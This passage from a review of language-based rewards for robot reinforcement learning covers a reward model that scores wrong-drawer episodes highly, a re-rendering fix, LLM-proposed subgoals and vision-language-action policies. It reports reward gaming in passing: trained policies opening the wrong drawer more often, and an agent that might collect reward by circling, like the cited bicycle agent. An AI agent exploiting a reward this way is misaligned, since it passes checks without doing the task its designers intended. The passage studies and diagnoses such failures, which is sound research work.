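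The researchers explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Under this formula, the best policy reweights the starting frequency of each outcome by the exponential of its reward. Suppose an episode with the right drawer becomes three times as likely, relative to an episode in which nothing happens, and one with the wrong drawer becomes twice as likely because it scores a little lower. The weights are then 17.2 × 3 = 51.6 for the right drawer, 14.1 × 2 = 28.2 for the wrong one and 68.7 for the rest, or 35%, 19% and 46% of the total. Wrong drawers become more frequent even though the model scores right ones higher, because both replace episodes in which nothing happens.

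This explanation also lets researchers check a reward model before training by comparing the score of each kind of failure with the scores of the episodes it could replace. In a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the share of wrong cubes from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The check was right in all nine cases where they used it.

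The last row of the table is their fix. The program re-renders each episode with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. This needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, the kind of privileged access that scoring from images was supposed to remove.

The effect also appeared when the researchers ran the trained policies on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the repaired reward. The simulated scene made the mistake easier because the upper drawer was already partly open, and the mistake may be less common in other scenes.

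Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate reward models lead to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. Both findings can be true, because better average accuracy helps the agent succeed more often but barely reflects a rare failure that looks like a success. Training then makes that failure more common.

### Subgoals proposed by a model

The third idea is to give the agent goals described in language. IMAGINE invented these goals by swapping words. ELLM, the method in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), instead gives a language model a description of the agent's current situation and has it suggest goals. The agent earns an intrinsic reward when it accomplishes one.

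The paper's objection to novelty bonuses, including those of Tam and Mu and their colleagues, is that an agent can keep finding new things that no person would care about, such as every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. If an agent in a survival game stands empty-handed next to a tree, a novelty bonus may reward walking round the tree as much as chopping it down, whereas a language model will probably suggest collecting wood. Agents trained on such suggestions, without any task, covered more useful behaviours and afterwards matched or beat the baselines on specific tasks.

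Huang and colleagues' poor results with ELLM− concern the judgement of success rather than these suggestions, because people had written the goals in that version. Judging success is still the weak point, since something has to decide whether the agent has reached the goal the model proposed.

Later work has mostly dealt with other problems. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that ELLM and a successor, AdaRefiner, call the language model too often to be practical, and it reports preliminary experiments with guidance written as code. Code needs no further calls to the model, but it can test only what the environment exposes. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the language model plans over a graph of dependencies between subgoals, and a second model critiques the plans.

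*Hybrid LLM-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks* (2026) combines subgoals from a language model with rewards for approaching the goal and penalties for leaving the plan. It does not require the rewards and penalties to have the potential-based form, so an agent may be able to collect reward by going in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent did.

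Language models also don't remove the need for a measure of novelty. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent built on a pretrained model had to choose its own goals over a long period. It kept generating the same tasks, and its choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### Policies that take instructions directly

All these methods assume that turning a sentence into a reward is worthwhile, usually because a reward should transfer to new environments better than a policy does. The rival approach is to train one large policy on recordings of many robots, with the instruction as an input. Such policies are often called vision-language-action models, and examples include π0 and π0.5, both cited in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The developers of π0.5 claim that it generalises to open-ended environments.

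With this approach, the robot can attempt a new instruction immediately, without the map or further training that Fu and colleagues' agent needed to use its learned reward.

Yu and colleagues favour rewards over large learned policies, partly because such policies need a lot of data. Their comparison doesn't settle which works better, because the baseline was a set of ready-made skills.

Lee and colleagues' experiment on the real arm is more direct. The starting policy had learned many tasks but rarely succeeded in the new settings. After training with a reward model that had also never seen those tasks, it succeeded in at least half of the trials. In this case the reward model generalized better than the policy, but the experiment covered only one policy and two tasks, so it is little evidence about the strongest current policies. The reward model also worked only because the pretrained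 policy supplied the exploration that Fu and colleagues' agent had lacked. Training took 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes, which is far too few for an arm that starts from random movements.

The two routes are therefore less opposed than the argument suggests. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that even when a language model writes the reward, as in Eureka, the robot still runs a trained policy. Recent robot work has often reversed this order, first training a policy from demonstrations and then using a reward model to improve it on a particular task.
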